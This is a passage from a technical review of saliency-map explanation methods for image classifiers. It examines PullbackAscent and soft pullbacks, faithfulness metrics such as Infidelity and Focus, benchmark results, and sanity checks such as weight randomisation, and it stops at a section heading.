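In the examples that Satkiewicz and colleagues print, PullbackAscent adds recognisable parts of the chosen class to photographs. This happens on ResNet50, VGG11 and PVT, with classes such as mosque, mud turtle and sidewinder. GradientAscent with the same settings mostly produces noise. Feature visualisation needed strong restrictions and thousands of steps to produce readable images, so it is striking that PullbackAscent produces them in five or ten steps with no explicit image prior.

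It also suggests that the class patterns were already available in the pretrained weights. A generative model can add an ostrich's neck that it learned in its own training, but PullbackAscent can get one only from the classifier. The photograph's edges and shapes can make the result look more coherent, but they don't provide the features of a class that is absent from the photograph.

The softened backward pass may nonetheless act partly as a prior, because spreading the signal over a pooling block removes some of the fine patterns that frequency penalties target. Satkiewicz and colleagues also chose the step size and number of steps partly for visual clarity, so these settings aren't neutral. GradientAscent might do better with its own settings, although Olah and colleagues' experience with step sizes suggests that its results would still look noisy. More steps make the class features more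 pronounced but worsen several benchmark scores.

Apart from PullbackAscent, recent work on pullbacks has focused on heatmaps. Satkiewicz and colleagues cite DAVE (2026), a method for vision transformers that averages pullbacks over noisy and spatially transformed copies of the image. DAVE uses random transformations, as feature visualisation does, but to produce a single explanation without ascent.

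### The ostrich images

One set of pictures shows PullbackAscent applied to random ImageNet photographs with the target class "ostrich". After ten steps, necks, eyes, beaks and plumage appear, although none of the photographs contains an ostrich.

One can read these images as explanations of the photographs. Satkiewicz and colleagues describe the method as transforming existing structures towards the target. If a neck grows out of a curved branch, the branch may already have been weak evidence for an ostrich. The picture would then show a response that was too faint to affect the classification.

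The other reading is that they show what most activates the class "ostrich", and that the method would draw an ostrich whatever the photograph. Hamblin, Fel and colleagues ran into this problem when they accentuated a photograph of an iguana towards the classes it inhibited most, including "schoolbus". The image changed substantially, and a viewer might have concluded that the network had detected something like a bus in the iguana. They also point out that an image that already shows a feature at full strength does not change. The amount of change is therefore a poor measure of how much of the feature was there.

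Their remedy is a mask that shows the accentuated parts only where a separate heatmap's values are high compared with those in heatmaps of many other images. The iguana image would then show no bus if no region of it supports that class. PullbackAscent has no such mask.

The second reading fits the later steps better. Only the first direction is computed from the original photograph. The second is computed from an image that already contains a trace of ostrich, and by the tenth the direction depends largely on what earlier steps have added. The total therefore shows what would raise the network's ostrich score rather than why the photograph received its original score. The two are closer for the class the network predicted, because the steps can strengthen features that are already present.

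Comparing the results on very different photographs could distinguish between these readings. The ostrich mostly reflects the class if it appears in the same form and place on all of them. If it follows the branches and outlines of each photograph, the image also matters, though one would still have to remove a branch and see whether the ostrich score falls.

Recognisable features may not belong to the target class. When Linse and colleagues raised the slope in the backward pass to 0.3, far above the best range, ascent towards "poncho" produced animal faces. They suspect that a face-processing part of ResNet18 dominated the signal. An ostrich's eye and beak also form an animal face, so it would be worth checking whether they appear when the target is a class such as "mosque".

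## Do the explanations predict how the score changes?

An explanation that gives every pixel a value implies a prediction of how the score changes when the image changes. The predicted change is the sum, over all pixels, of each pixel's value times the amount that pixel changes. One can test this prediction by changing the image and running the classifier again. Most measures of faithfulness are versions of this test, but they differ in which pixels they change, by how much, and how they compare the predicted change with the actual one.

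### Infidelity

Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, define Infidelity as the average squared error of the prediction,

Infidelity = E[(φ·I − (s(x) − s(x − I)))²],

where φ is the explanation and I is a random change that the test subtracts from the image x. Lower values are better. Whoever runs the test chooses the distribution of I, which could be faint noise or the replacement of whole patches.

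At the image (3, 1, 2), the three-pixel network from the first worked example has gradient (1, −2, −1), and SmoothGrad with σ = 0.5 gives about (1, −1.28, −1.72). In this example, the test sets one pixel at a time to zero.

| Pixel set to zero | Actual drop in score | Gradient predicts | Squared error | SmoothGrad predicts | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Second | −2 | −2 | 0 | −1.28 | 0.52 |
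| Third | −6.5 | −2 | 20.25 | −3.44 | 9.36 |

The Infidelity is 8.1 for the gradient and 4.6 for SmoothGrad. Darkening the third pixel opens the gate of neuron B, an effect that the gradient leaves out and SmoothGrad partly includes. But if the test lowers each pixel by only 0.1, no gate changes, and the Infidelity is exactly 0 for the gradient and 0.003 for SmoothGrad. The ranking therefore depends on how much the test changes the pixels.

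For any distribution of changes, Yeh and colleagues derive the explanation with the lowest Infidelity. It is a least-squares fit to the changes in the score,

φ* = E[IIᵀ]⁻¹ E[I·(s(x) − s(x − I))].

In the example, this is (0.33, −2, −3.25), each actual drop divided by the pixel's value. If the changes are tiny and affect one pixel at a time, the best explanation is the gradient. Other distributions of changes lead to other known methods, such as occlusion, which measures the effect of covering each pixel. A low Infidelity therefore means that a map predicts the effects of one particular set of changes well.

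### Why smoothing can lower Infidelity

Smoothing might seem to make a map more stable at the cost of describing the network less accurately. Yeh and colleagues prove that it can improve both. They show that the Infidelity of a smoothed explanation is at most

C₂ / (1 − 2√C₁)

times the average Infidelity of the original explanation at nearby images. C₁ is small if the score responds to the change I in much the same way at all these images, while the explanation varies a lot. C₂ is small if the explanation's errors at nearby images have different signs and cancel when averaged. The bound is useful only if C₁ is below 1/4, since otherwise the denominator is zero or negative.

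The earlier one-pixel score, s(x) = x + 0.01·sin(1000x), meets both conditions. Lowering x by 0.5 always lowers the score by about 0.5. The raw gradient predicts a drop of anywhere from −4.5 to 5.5, depending on x, while the smoothed gradient predicts a drop of 0.5.

In their experiments on MNIST digits, SmoothGrad cut the gradient's Infidelity from 4.12 to 1.84. On ImageNet, with gradients multiplied by the image, it roughly halved the maps' sensitivity to small changes (from 1.16 to 0.59) but barely altered Infidelity (from 0.25 to 0.24). The explanation fitted to minimise Infidelity on ImageNet had an Infidelity of 0.04, but its sensitivity was 1.33, higher than the raw gradient's. In practice, then, a more stable explanation does not always predict score changes more accurately.

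Yeh and colleagues also tested explanations on images with a picture of a bird or frog in one half and a caption in the other. Each classifier relied on only one half, and the researchers knew which. Sixteen people looked at the explanations and said which half the classifier used. They were right 47% of the time with gradients (Infidelity 0.55), 50% with SmoothGrad (0.38) and 88% with the explanation that minimises Infidelity (0.00). Guessing would give 50%, so SmoothGrad's lower Infidelity did not help people identify the half. The explanation that minimises Infidelity had an advantage, because the researchers had fitted it to changes that covered exactly one half of the image.

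### Faithfulness Correlation and Monotonicity Correlation

*Evaluating and Aggregating Feature-based Model Explanations* (Bhatt, Weller and Moura, 2020) introduced Faithfulness Correlation. The test hides a random set of pixels, adds up the explanation's values for those pixels, and records how far the score drops. It repeats this for many random sets, then computes the Pearson correlation between the sums and the drops. The correlation is 1 if the drops increase linearly with the sums and about 0 if the two are unrelated.

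Faithfulness Correlation assumes that the value an explanation gives a pixel measures the effect of hiding that pixel. A gradient measures the effect per unit of change, so even a perfect gradient can do badly. For example, suppose the score is s = x₁ + 2x₂, the image is (0.8, 0.1), and pixels are hidden by setting them to 0. The gradient is (1, 2), but hiding the first pixel lowers the score by 0.8 and hiding the second lowers it by 0.2. If each pixel is hidden on its own, the gradient's Faithfulness Correlation is −1, while its Infidelity is 0.

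Monotonicity Correlation sorts the pixels by the absolute value of the explanation and divides them into groups of equal size. It repeatedly replaces each group with random values and measures the average squared change in the score, relative to the original score. It then uses the Spearman correlation, which compares only rankings, to check whether replacing groups with larger absolute explanation values changes the score more. *GLEAMS* (2024) explains that the measure is high if the model becomes very imprecise without the features that the explanation rates highly.

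Monotonicity Correlation ignores signs, so it cannot detect when a map confuses evidence for a class with evidence against it. It also tests different maps on different changes to the photograph. For example, the top group of pixels may cover a dog's head in a smooth map but is scattered over the photograph in a speckled one.

### Max Sensitivity and Focus

Max Sensitivity and Focus do not check predictions of the score. Max Sensitivity adds small random changes δ to the image and finds the largest relative change in the map,

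max ‖e(x + δ) − e(x)‖ / ‖e(x)‖,

where e(x) is the map for image x. If the two maps had the same length but nothing in common, the result would be √2, or about 1.41. Yeh and colleagues, who defined the measure without the division, point out that a map that never changes gets a perfect score. The measure also assumes that the network itself responds similarly to both images.

Focus uses mosaics. Arias-Duart, Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues (2021), in *Focus! Rating XAI Methods and Finding Biases*, arrange four photographs in a square, two from the target class and two from other classes. They compute a map for the target class and measure

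Focus = positive values on the two target photographs / positive values on the whole mosaic.

A map unrelated to the photographs would score about 0.5. Each quarter is an ordinary photograph, so only the borders are unlike the training images, which is an advantage over hiding pixels.

Focus assumes that evidence for a class lies mostly in photographs of that class. In one of Arias-Duart and colleagues' mosaics, the map for "peacock" highlighted a round mark on an iguana's jaw, which looks like the eyespot on a peacock feather. If the network responds to the mark, a correct map gets a lower score for highlighting it. The original score also discards negative values. *Classification Metrics for Image Explanations* (2024) adds measures that count them.

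### Soft pullbacks against gradients

The main numerical evidence for soft pullbacks is a benchmark by Satkiewicz and colleagues. They used 1,000 ImageNet validation images, 1,000 mosaics for Focus, and three pretrained networks (ResNet50, VGG11 and the transformer PVT). They replaced the gradient with a pullback in four otherwise unchanged procedures: a single backward pass, ascent, SmoothGrad, and FusionGrad, which also adds noise to the weights. They did not soften the pullbacks on PVT.

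To estimate the uncertainty, they calculated the difference between the two scores for each image and randomly resampled the 1,000 differences 10,000 times. The bootstrap interval is the range that contains the middle 95% of the resampled averages. Pullbacks count as better if the whole interval is on the side of zero that favors them.

| Measure | Pullback better | Pullback worse | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
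| Infidelity | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| Focus | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| Max Sensitivity | 11 | 1 | 0 |
| Faithfulness Correlation | 6 | 1 | 5 |
| Monotonicity Correlation | 5 | 5 | 2 |
| Total | 46 | 7 | 7 |

The total of 46 out of 60 thus comes mostly from three measures. The result on Monotonicity Correlation is a tie. Pullbacks were clearly better in only one of the 12 comparisons that used the correlation measures and the two procedures that already average over noise.

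The next table gives the average scores in the order ResNet50 / PVT / VGG11. It includes the established methods Integrated Gradients, GradientShap (which samples its baseline images at random), and DeepLift (which passes differences from a reference image back through the network). Lower is better for Infidelity and Max Sensitivity, and higher is better for the other metrics.

| Method | Infidelity | Focus | Faithfulness Correlation | Monotonicity Correlation | Max Sensitivity |
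|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 83.3 / 8.9 / 100.1 | 0.63 / 0.56 / 0.54 | 0.24 / 0.11 / 0.46 | 0.28 / 0.19 / 0.32 | 0.95 / 1.03 / 0.90 |
| Soft pullback | 6.0 / 6.3 / 16.3 | 0.75 / 0.62 / 0.61 | 0.39 / 0.12 / 0.61 | 0.42 / 0.16 / 0.38 | 0.12 / 1.07 / 0.21 |
| GradientAscent | 29.5 / 4.5 / 18.5 | 0.58 / 0.55 / 0.56 | 0.28 / 0.12 / 0.51 | 0.23 / 0.16 / 0.23 | 1.27 / 1.24 / 1.22 |
| PullbackAscent | 5.4 / 1.6 / 5.6 | 0.73 / 0.55 / 0.62 | 0.38 / 0.12 / 0.57 | 0.42 / 0.22 / 0.31 | 0.24 / 0.86 / 0.39 |
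| SmoothGrad | 66.9 / 8.8 / 52.0 | 0.64 / 0.59 / 0.56 | 0.33 / 0.10 / 0.51 | 0.36 / 0.28 / 0.39 | 0.64 / 0.57 / 0.78 |
| SmoothGrad with soft pullbacks | 8.1 / 5.0 / 14.0 | 0.71 / 0.64 / 0.63 | 0.33 / 0.10 / 0.55 | 0.35 / 0.23 / 0.31 | 0.22 / 0.52 / 0.40 |
| FusionGrad | 58.5 / 6.7 / 38.7 | 0.63 / 0.61 / 0.56 | 0.34 / 0.10 / 0.51 | 0.36 / 0.26 / 0.36 | 0.86 / 0.98 / 0.96 |
| FusionGrad with soft pullbacks | 10.1 / 5.2 / 16.1 | 0.69 / 0.61 / 0.61 | 0.31 / 0.09 / 0.51 | 0.35 / 0.20 / 0.32 | 0.36 / 0.75 / 0.51 |
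| Integrated Gradients | 66.8 / 12.6 / 75.8 | 0.63 / 0.57 / 0.55 | 0.24 / 0.07 / 0.43 | 0.35 / 0.17 / 0.38 | 0.79 / 1.37 / 0.75 |
| GradientShap | 69.1 / 12.4 / 76.1 | 0.62 / 0.56 / 0.55 | 0.23 / 0.07 / 0.43 | 0.34 / 0.17 / 0.38 | 1.40 / 2.47 / 1.09 |
| DeepLift | 73.2 / 13.1 / 85.7 | 0.62 / 0.55 / 0.54 | 0.20 / 0.09 / 0.36 | 0.32 / 0.19 / 0.36 | 0.98 / 1.05 / 0.93 |

Infidelity is in squared units of the score, so its values can be compared only within the same network. A method based on pullbacks had the best average in 13 of the 15 combinations of network and measure. SmoothGrad was best in the other two, which were Monotonicity Correlation on PVT and on VGG11.

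### What softening, ascent and noise each contribute

On ResNet50, almost all of the improvement in Infidelity comes from softening the gates. One soft pullback cuts it from 83.3 to 6.0, and five steps of ascent cut it only a little further, to 5.4.

On PVT, most of the improvement comes from ascent. A single pullback lowers Infidelity from 8.9 to 6.3, while ascent lowers it to 4.5 with plain gradients and to 1.6 with pullbacks. VGG11 lies in between, with an Infidelity of 16.3 from softening alone, 18.5 from ascent with plain gradients, and 5.6 from both together.

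Adding noise to the image lowers the Infidelity of soft pullbacks on PVT (from 6.3 to 5.0) and VGG11 (from 16.3 to 14.0) but raises it on ResNet50 (from 6.0 to 8.1). This may be because softening has already removed most of the instability on ResNet50, so the noise mainly moves the map away from the photograph. On PVT, the pullback is as unstable as the gradient, so averaging can still remove some of that instability.

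The GradientAscent results also show that a map's appearance can be a poor guide to how well it predicts score changes. GradientAscent's maps mostly look like noise, and with a Max Sensitivity of 1.27 on ResNet50, the maps of two nearly identical images can have little in common. Yet its Infidelity is lower than SmoothGrad's on all three networks.

### Temperatures, steps and step sizes

Satkiewicz and colleagues then varied one setting at a time. For a single soft pullback, the temperature of the ReLU gates had these effects on Infidelity:

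| ReLU temperature | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 (default) | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 25.5 | 7.8 | 6.1 | 6.0 | 6.6 |
| VGG11 | 38.2 | 25.6 | 19.0 | 16.3 | 14.6 |

PullbackAscent was less sensitive to the temperature, with Infidelity between 5.4 and 8.4 on ResNet50 and between 5.6 and 6.5 on VGG11. Raising the temperature from 0.6 to 1 made the maps more stable but lowered both correlation measures.

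On VGG11, raising the max-pooling temperature made a single soft pullback more stable but worsened its Infidelity. With almost hard pooling (0.01), Infidelity was 9.1 and Max Sensitivity was 0.56. At the default temperature of 0.3, Infidelity rose to 16.3 and Max Sensitivity fell to 0.21. At 0.5, Infidelity rose further to 24.1, while Max Sensitivity stayed at 0.21. On ResNet50, Infidelity hardly changed across the same temperatures (5.8, 6.0 and 6.1), but Max Sensitivity again fell, from 0.33 to 0.12 and 0.11.

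PVT's GELU gates already follow Φ(z), which corresponds to a temperature of 1. Doubling this temperature worsened all five measures for both the pullback and PullbackAscent. Monotonicity Correlation for the pullback fell from 0.16 to 0.02. Raising the temperature of the attention layers to 5, which makes their weights more even, slightly improved Infidelity and Max Sensitivity but lowered the other three measures.

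Increasing the number of ascent steps improved some scores and worsened others:

| Steps | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 (default) | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infidelity, ResNet50 | 6.0 | 5.5 | 5.4 | 5.4 | 5.5 |
| Infidelity, PVT | 6.2 | 2.7 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| Infidelity, VGG11 | 15.9 | 9.0 | 6.8 | 5.6 | 5.1 |
| Focus, ResNet50 | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.75 | 0.73 | 0.67 |
| Focus, PVT | 0.62 | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.55 | 0.54 |
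| Focus, VGG11 | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.62 | 0.61 |

Most of the pictures in the paper use ten steps, the setting with the lowest Focus on every network. With more steps, Max Sensitivity rose on the two convolutional networks, from 0.12 to 0.36 on ResNet50 and from 0.21 to 0.52 on VGG11, but fell on PVT.

Smaller steps usually improved Focus. On ResNet50, reducing the step size from 20 to 5 raised Focus from 0.73 to 0.77, while Infidelity stayed at 5.4. Increasing the step size from 20 to 40 lowered Focus to 0.69.

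The step sizes also help explain why ascent lowers Infidelity. Five steps of length 5 move the image by at most 25, about as far as one step of length 20. But on VGG11, Infidelity was 6.3 with the five short steps and 15.9 with the single step, and on PVT it was 2.0 and 6.2. The gain therefore comes from recomputing the direction at several nearby images rather than from moving far from the photograph.

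### How strong is this evidence?

Satkiewicz and colleagues tested their own method, after trying out its settings on smaller sets of validation images. They ran GradientAscent with the step size and number of steps they recommend for PullbackAscent. This could have exaggerated the differences, but it can't explain the main result on ResNet50. Even at the worst temperature they tried, a soft pullback had an Infidelity of 25.5, compared with 83.3 for the gradient.

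Chance cannot explain the overall pattern either. The scores vary greatly between images, and the gradient's Infidelity on ResNet50 has a standard deviation of 68. Comparing the two methods on the same image removes much of this variation, and the average difference of 77.3 has an interval from 73.3 to 81.4. The intervals are not adjusted for the number of comparisons, so about 3 of the 60 would exclude zero even if pullbacks made no difference. Borderline results therefore deserve caution, including PullbackAscent's improvement of only 0.004 in Focus on PVT. The intervals also reflect uncertainty from the choice of images but not from the choice of networks.

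The settings of the measures matter more. The researchers used Quantus, an open-source toolkit for evaluating explanations, but changed several of its defaults. For Faithfulness Correlation, they hid patches instead of scattered pixels, arguing that the evidence in photographs consists of edges, textures and parts of objects. They also used the maps' absolute values, which removes the difference between evidence for and against the class. These choices are reasonable for photographs, but scores with the original settings would show how much of the advantage depends on them.

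Each map was multiplied by the factor that gives it the lowest error before Infidelity was computed. A map that predicts every change three times too large therefore gets the same Infidelity as one that predicts the right size. If the best factor was found exactly for each image, no map can do worse than a blank one, because the factor can always be zero. In that case, the average squared change in the score on ResNet50, which is the Infidelity of a blank map, must be at least 83.3, and soft pullbacks account for at least 93% of it.

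That is a surprisingly good fit for a method whose Faithfulness Correlation is only 0.39. This may be because the two measures use different changes to the image, or because a map can get a low Infidelity just by predicting that every random patch lowers the score by a similar amount. Suppose three patches lower the score by 8, 9 and 10, and a map predicts 10, 9 and 8. The correlation is −1 because the order is reversed, but the mean squared error is only 2.7, compared with 81.7 for a blank map.

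The photograph itself would be a useful control for this, because it contains no information about the network. Pixel values run from −1 to 1 and the random replacements average 0, so using the photograph as the map still predicts a drop for every patch on average. If the photograph also had a low Infidelity, much of the pullbacks' advantage might come from predicting the average drop.

The comparison with Integrated Gradients, GradientShap and DeepLift is also uneven. In their usual form, these methods multiply gradients or similar quantities by the pixels' differences from a baseline, so their values already include the size of one particular change. Infidelity then multiplies those values by a change again. Yeh and colleagues recommend comparing such maps separately from gradients and adjusting the measure for them. The repeated multiplication may partly explain why these three methods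 have high Infidelity.

### The missing baselines

The pullback benchmark leaves out Grad-CAM and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which had the best Focus in most of the tests by Arias-Duart and colleagues. LRP passes the score being explained back through the network, using rules that divide it among each neuron's inputs according to their contributions. On ImageNet with ResNet-18, Grad-CAM and LRP both had a Focus of 0.88, and SmoothGrad had 0.58. With VGG16, Grad-CAM had 0.84, LRP 0.79 and SmoothGrad 0.54. SmoothGrad did similarly in the pullback benchmark (0.64 on ResNet50 and 0.56 on VGG11), where the best pullback methods reached 0.75 and 0.63. The two studies used different networks and mosaics, but Grad-CAM and LRP would probably have beaten pullbacks on Focus.

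However, Grad-CAM has an easier task because it normally explains only the part of the network after the last convolutional layer, where the features are already well localised, as Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2023) point out in *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations*. When they applied the methods to the same layer, some of the differences in performance almost disappeared. Integrated Gradients and gradient times input performed about as well as Grad-CAM at the last layer, and Grad-CAM performed poorly at early layers.

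LRP is the more important omission because it localised well all the way back to the pixels. But its success depended on the choice of rules, and the best version passed back only positive contributions, which suits a measure that ignores negative values.

Rao and colleagues also show why a low localisation score need not mean the map is wrong. In an ordinary classifier, the score for a class depends on the whole mosaic, so a dog of one breed can raise the score for another breed. When they cut connections so that each photograph could affect only its own output, the gradient-based methods highlighted almost nothing outside the correct photograph, because the gradient is zero wherever pixels cannot affect the score. A map with a Focus of 0.55 may therefore highlight only pixels that affect the score.

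### Measures that rank explanations in opposite orders

In the pullback benchmark, the ranking of methods sometimes reverses from one metric to another. On PVT, a single pullback has a lower Infidelity than SmoothGrad (6.3 against 8.8), but SmoothGrad has the better Monotonicity Correlation (0.28 against 0.16) and Max Sensitivity (0.57 against 1.07). PullbackAscent has by far the lowest Infidelity on PVT, yet its Focus is no higher than the raw gradient's.

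Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, argue that such reversals are not just measurement error. They prove that Infidelity can rank two explanations in the opposite order from two other common measures, sufficiency and comprehensiveness. Sufficiency measures how much the score falls if one keeps only the features that the explanation selects, and comprehensiveness measures how much it falls if one removes them. These two measures can also contradict each other. Shanklin and colleagues also review earlier work by Tomsett and colleagues, who applied reliability tests from psychometrics and found that measures for saliency maps do not capture a single notion of fidelity.

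Shanklin and colleagues describe each measure by three choices: which inputs it compares with the original, what counts as a good result for each comparison, and how it combines the results. The word "faithfulness" doesn't specify these choices, so someone has to justify them for a particular use. Replacing patches is a sensible comparison for finding out whether a classifier recognises huskies by the snow, but it would miss the faint patterns that matter to someone looking for adversarial weaknesses.

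This is a reason to report several measures, but not to count wins across them. The count of 46 improvements gives Max Sensitivity the same weight as Infidelity, even though a constant map would score perfectly on Max Sensitivity. For a user who cared only about ranking pixels by the size of their effect, Monotonicity Correlation would be the most relevant of the five measures, and pullbacks have no general advantage on it.

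### Do patch tests favour smooth maps?

Soft pullbacks are smoother than gradients, so a test that rewards smoothness itself would be biased towards them. If a test changes all pixels of a patch by the same amount, the predicted score change depends only on the sum of the map's values over the patch. For the two-pixel model with weights (3, −1), the maps (3, −1) and (1, 1) both predict that raising both pixels by 0.1 raises the score by 0.2. Such a test neither helps nor hurts the smooth map for leaving out the fine pattern. If each pixel in the patch gets its own random value, the fine pattern affects the score change, and the exact weights predict it better than the smooth map does.

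The pooling results on VGG11 also suggest that smoother explanations do not automatically score better on Infidelity. Softer pooling spreads the signal more evenly over neighbouring positions, but it worsened Infidelity from 9.1 to 24.1.

Tests that remove pixels and retrain the network are more vulnerable. Hooker and colleagues introduced the best-known one, ROAR (remove and retrain), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018). ROAR removes the pixels that a map ranks highest from every training and test image, trains a new network on the altered images, and measures its accuracy. A larger drop counts in favour of the map. Without retraining, accuracy might fall only because the network had never seen images with missing pixels. Hooker and colleagues trained five networks for each method and proportion of removed pixels. Removing the pixels ranked highest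 by VarGrad or the squared version of SmoothGrad reduced accuracy more than removing pixels at random, but using plain SmoothGrad did not.

However, ROAR measures how much information about the class remains for a new network to learn from, not what the original network used. If two features are completely redundant, accuracy may not fall until both are removed, even if the original network relied on only one of them.

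Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, show that the shape of the removed area also affects accuracy after retraining. On a dataset of bird photographs, they removed half of each image at random, without using the network. Accuracy after retraining was 71% when they removed scattered pixels and 28% when they removed a single rectangle. A rectangle can hide the whole bird, whereas the pixels left around scattered gaps still show most of what was there.

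They then blurred finished maps. A Gaussian blur improved the ROAR result in 76 of 81 comparisons across three datasets, even though blurring uses only the map and so cannot add information about the network. Replacing each value with the largest one nearby improved the result in 74. On ROAD, a variant designed to reduce such distortions, the counts were 78 and 76. Some improvements were small, and the largest were on the bird photographs. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) reports a similar effect on CIFAR-10, where smoothing one method's maps closed the gap to two other methods with smoother maps.

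Blurring alone can also greatly raise localisation scores on mosaics for some networks, but it doesn't help every map. Rao and colleagues found that on VGG19, pixel-level maps from Integrated Gradients localised better than last-layer Grad-CAM when the blur was wide enough. Blurring gradient times input also helped on VGG19, but not on ResNet networks or on a VGG19 with batch normalisation.

These results make a blurred raw gradient the obvious control for the pullback benchmark. In the closest existing test, Muzellec and colleagues removed the gradient's high frequencies on ResNet50, which improved one faithfulness measure but not another. If a blurred gradient had an Infidelity near 6 on ResNet50, softening the gates would offer little beyond what blurring does. If its Infidelity stayed near 83, the soft pullback's advantage would have to come from something other than smoothness.

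## Do the explanations depend on the model and on the class asked about?

An explanation that follows the outlines in a photograph can look convincing even if it has little to do with the network. To check for this, one can change the network's weights or the class being explained and see whether the explanation changes. An explanation that stays the same cannot show what the network learned or why it preferred one class to another.

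### Randomising the weights

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, replaced the learned weights of classifiers with random ones and compared the maps before and after. In the cascading test, they randomised the layers cumulatively from the output layer down to the first, which took 17 stages for Inception v3 on ImageNet. They also randomised one layer at a time while leaving the others trained.

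The maps from raw gradients and Grad-CAM changed, so these methods passed. The maps from Guided Backpropagation hardly changed, and neither did those from Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies them by a Grad-CAM heatmap.

In another test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the training labels and trained networks until they predicted the shuffled labels for more than 95% of the training images, which is possible only by memorisation. Gradient and SmoothGrad maps differed substantially from those of a network trained on the true labels. Guided Backpropagation's maps also changed, but they still gave positive values to most of a handwritten digit, so a person could easily have mistaken them for a sensible explanation.

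Some of the maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, an image filter that marks sharp transitions and uses no trained network. Even the plain gradient of an untrained network can show edges. Adebayo and colleagues show this for a network that applies one 3 × 3 filter and a ReLU at every position and adds up the results. The gradient at a pixel depends only on which of the nine ReLUs around it are active. In a uniform area, these ReLUs are all in the same state, so the gradient is constant. At an edge, some of them switch state, so the edge shows up in the map even if the filter is random.

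Passing the weight-randomisation test shows only that a map changes when the model's weights are randomised. A map of fresh random numbers would also pass, because it would look different every time.

### Choosing a measure of similarity

Whether a method passes can depend on how one compares the maps. In this example, the image has four pixels, and the gradient comes first from a trained network and then from a random one.

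| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Pixel 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Trained gradient | 1 | −2 | 1 | 3 |
| Trained gradient times input | 0.9 | −0.2 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Random gradient | −1 | 1 | −2 | 1 |
| Random gradient times input | −0.9 | 0.1 | −1.6 | 0 |

The rank correlation between the two products is −0.8 when their signs are kept and 0.8 when absolute values are used. The absolute values correlate positively because both maps are large where the image is bright and zero where it is black.

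Adebayo and colleagues found the same split on Inception v3. After they randomised several blocks of layers, the outline of a bird was still visible in the maps from gradient times input and Integrated Gradients, and the maps still scored as similar to the originals on measures based on absolute values or visual structure. But the signed rank correlation fell to zero almost as soon as they randomised the top layers.

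A sign flip can also make a map seem to change more than it does. Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019), in *When Explanations Lie*, found that randomising the last layer sometimes reversed the sign of an entire map while the same pixels stood out. They therefore compared both the new map and its inverted copy with the original and kept the higher similarity. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applies the test to its own network and reports higher similarity by absolute Pearson correlation than by absolute rank correlation, though neither measure has an agreed threshold for passing.

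Part of the original result also came from a bug in the code of Adebayo and colleagues, which Sixt and colleagues confirmed. The bug kept Guided Backpropagation's maps identical when the early layers changed. In experiments by Sixt and colleagues, the maps still stayed the same when the last layer was randomised. The failure is therefore narrower than first reported, but still serious, because the last layer determines which class the model predicts.

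### The effect of the task

The outcome of the test also depends on the images. In a photograph with one object on a plain background, a trained network and a random one may both produce a map of the object's outline, even if the trained network uses the object. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) shows this dependence experimentally and proposes tasks with several objects in each image, only one of which determines the label. In one task, each image contained a digit and a shape. One network learned to name the digit, another learned to name the shape, and a third had random weights.

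On such tasks, both plain gradients and Guided Backpropagation highlighted the relevant object, and their maps differed visibly from those of the random network. The modified test therefore gives no reason to prefer one method over the other.

This result does not prove that Guided Backpropagation's maps depend on the class. A network that learns only to name digits may develop early filters that ignore other shapes, and a map could reflect these filters without using the last layer. Testing for class dependence requires comparing maps for different classes in the same network.

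### Backward rules that lose the later layers

Sixt and colleagues explain why many altered rules for the backward pass make the map nearly independent of the later layers. One version of LRP, for example, passes the signal back only through positive contributions, so the backward pass through each layer multiplies the signal by a matrix with no negative entries.

Products of such matrices tend, under mild conditions, towards a matrix of rank 1, whose columns all point in the same direction. The signal that enters at the top can then change only the scale of the map, and not its pattern. Suppose every layer has two neurons and the matrix

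Z = [0.7, 0.4; 0.3, 0.6],

where the semicolon separates the rows. The signal is (1, 0) if one asks about "cat" and (0, 1) if one asks about "dog".

| Layers passed | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signal for "cat" | (0.70, 0.30) | (0.61, 0.39) | (0.58, 0.42) | (0.57, 0.43) |
| Signal for "dog" | (0.40, 0.60) | (0.52, 0.48) | (0.56, 0.44) | (0.57, 0.43) |

Each layer shrinks the difference between the signals to 30% of its previous size, and after five layers they agree to two decimal places. If the 0.4 becomes −0.4, the signals after five layers are (−0.14, 0.12) and (−0.16, −0.18), which are almost at right angles.

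Sixt and colleagues measured this effect in real networks, using 200 images per network. They started two random signals at the same layer and computed the cosine of the angle between them as they passed backwards. On VGG-16 and ResNet50, the cosine reached at least 0.99 for nearly all the altered rules they tested. The main exception was DeepLift, which lets positive and negative signals influence each other. When they removed this mixing, the signals converged under DeepLift too. SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients avoid the problem because they average ordinary gradients.

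The rules that converged also produced nearly identical maps for the correct class and a random class. For one photograph on VGG-16, the LRP maps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" were almost indistinguishable.

Rectified Gradient, which Kim and colleagues proposed to reduce noise in the maps, was among the methods that failed. PatternNet, by Kindermans and colleagues, also failed. It sends the signal back along directions learned from data. Its matrices can have negative entries, but most of the matrices stretch one direction far more than any other, so their product still converges. A common version of LRP that keeps some negative contributions also converged, so negative entries make convergence less likely but do not rule it out.

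Sixt and colleagues also examined a mixed form of LRP that uses a gradient-like rule in the final dense layers and a converging rule in the convolutional ones. On VGG-16, changing the weights mostly changed how strongly the maps highlighted each region, not the details within it. Such maps could still do well on a mosaic of photographs, because finding the right photograph requires only coarse differences. A high Focus score therefore does not show that the details inside an object depend on the class.

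### Reconstructing the image

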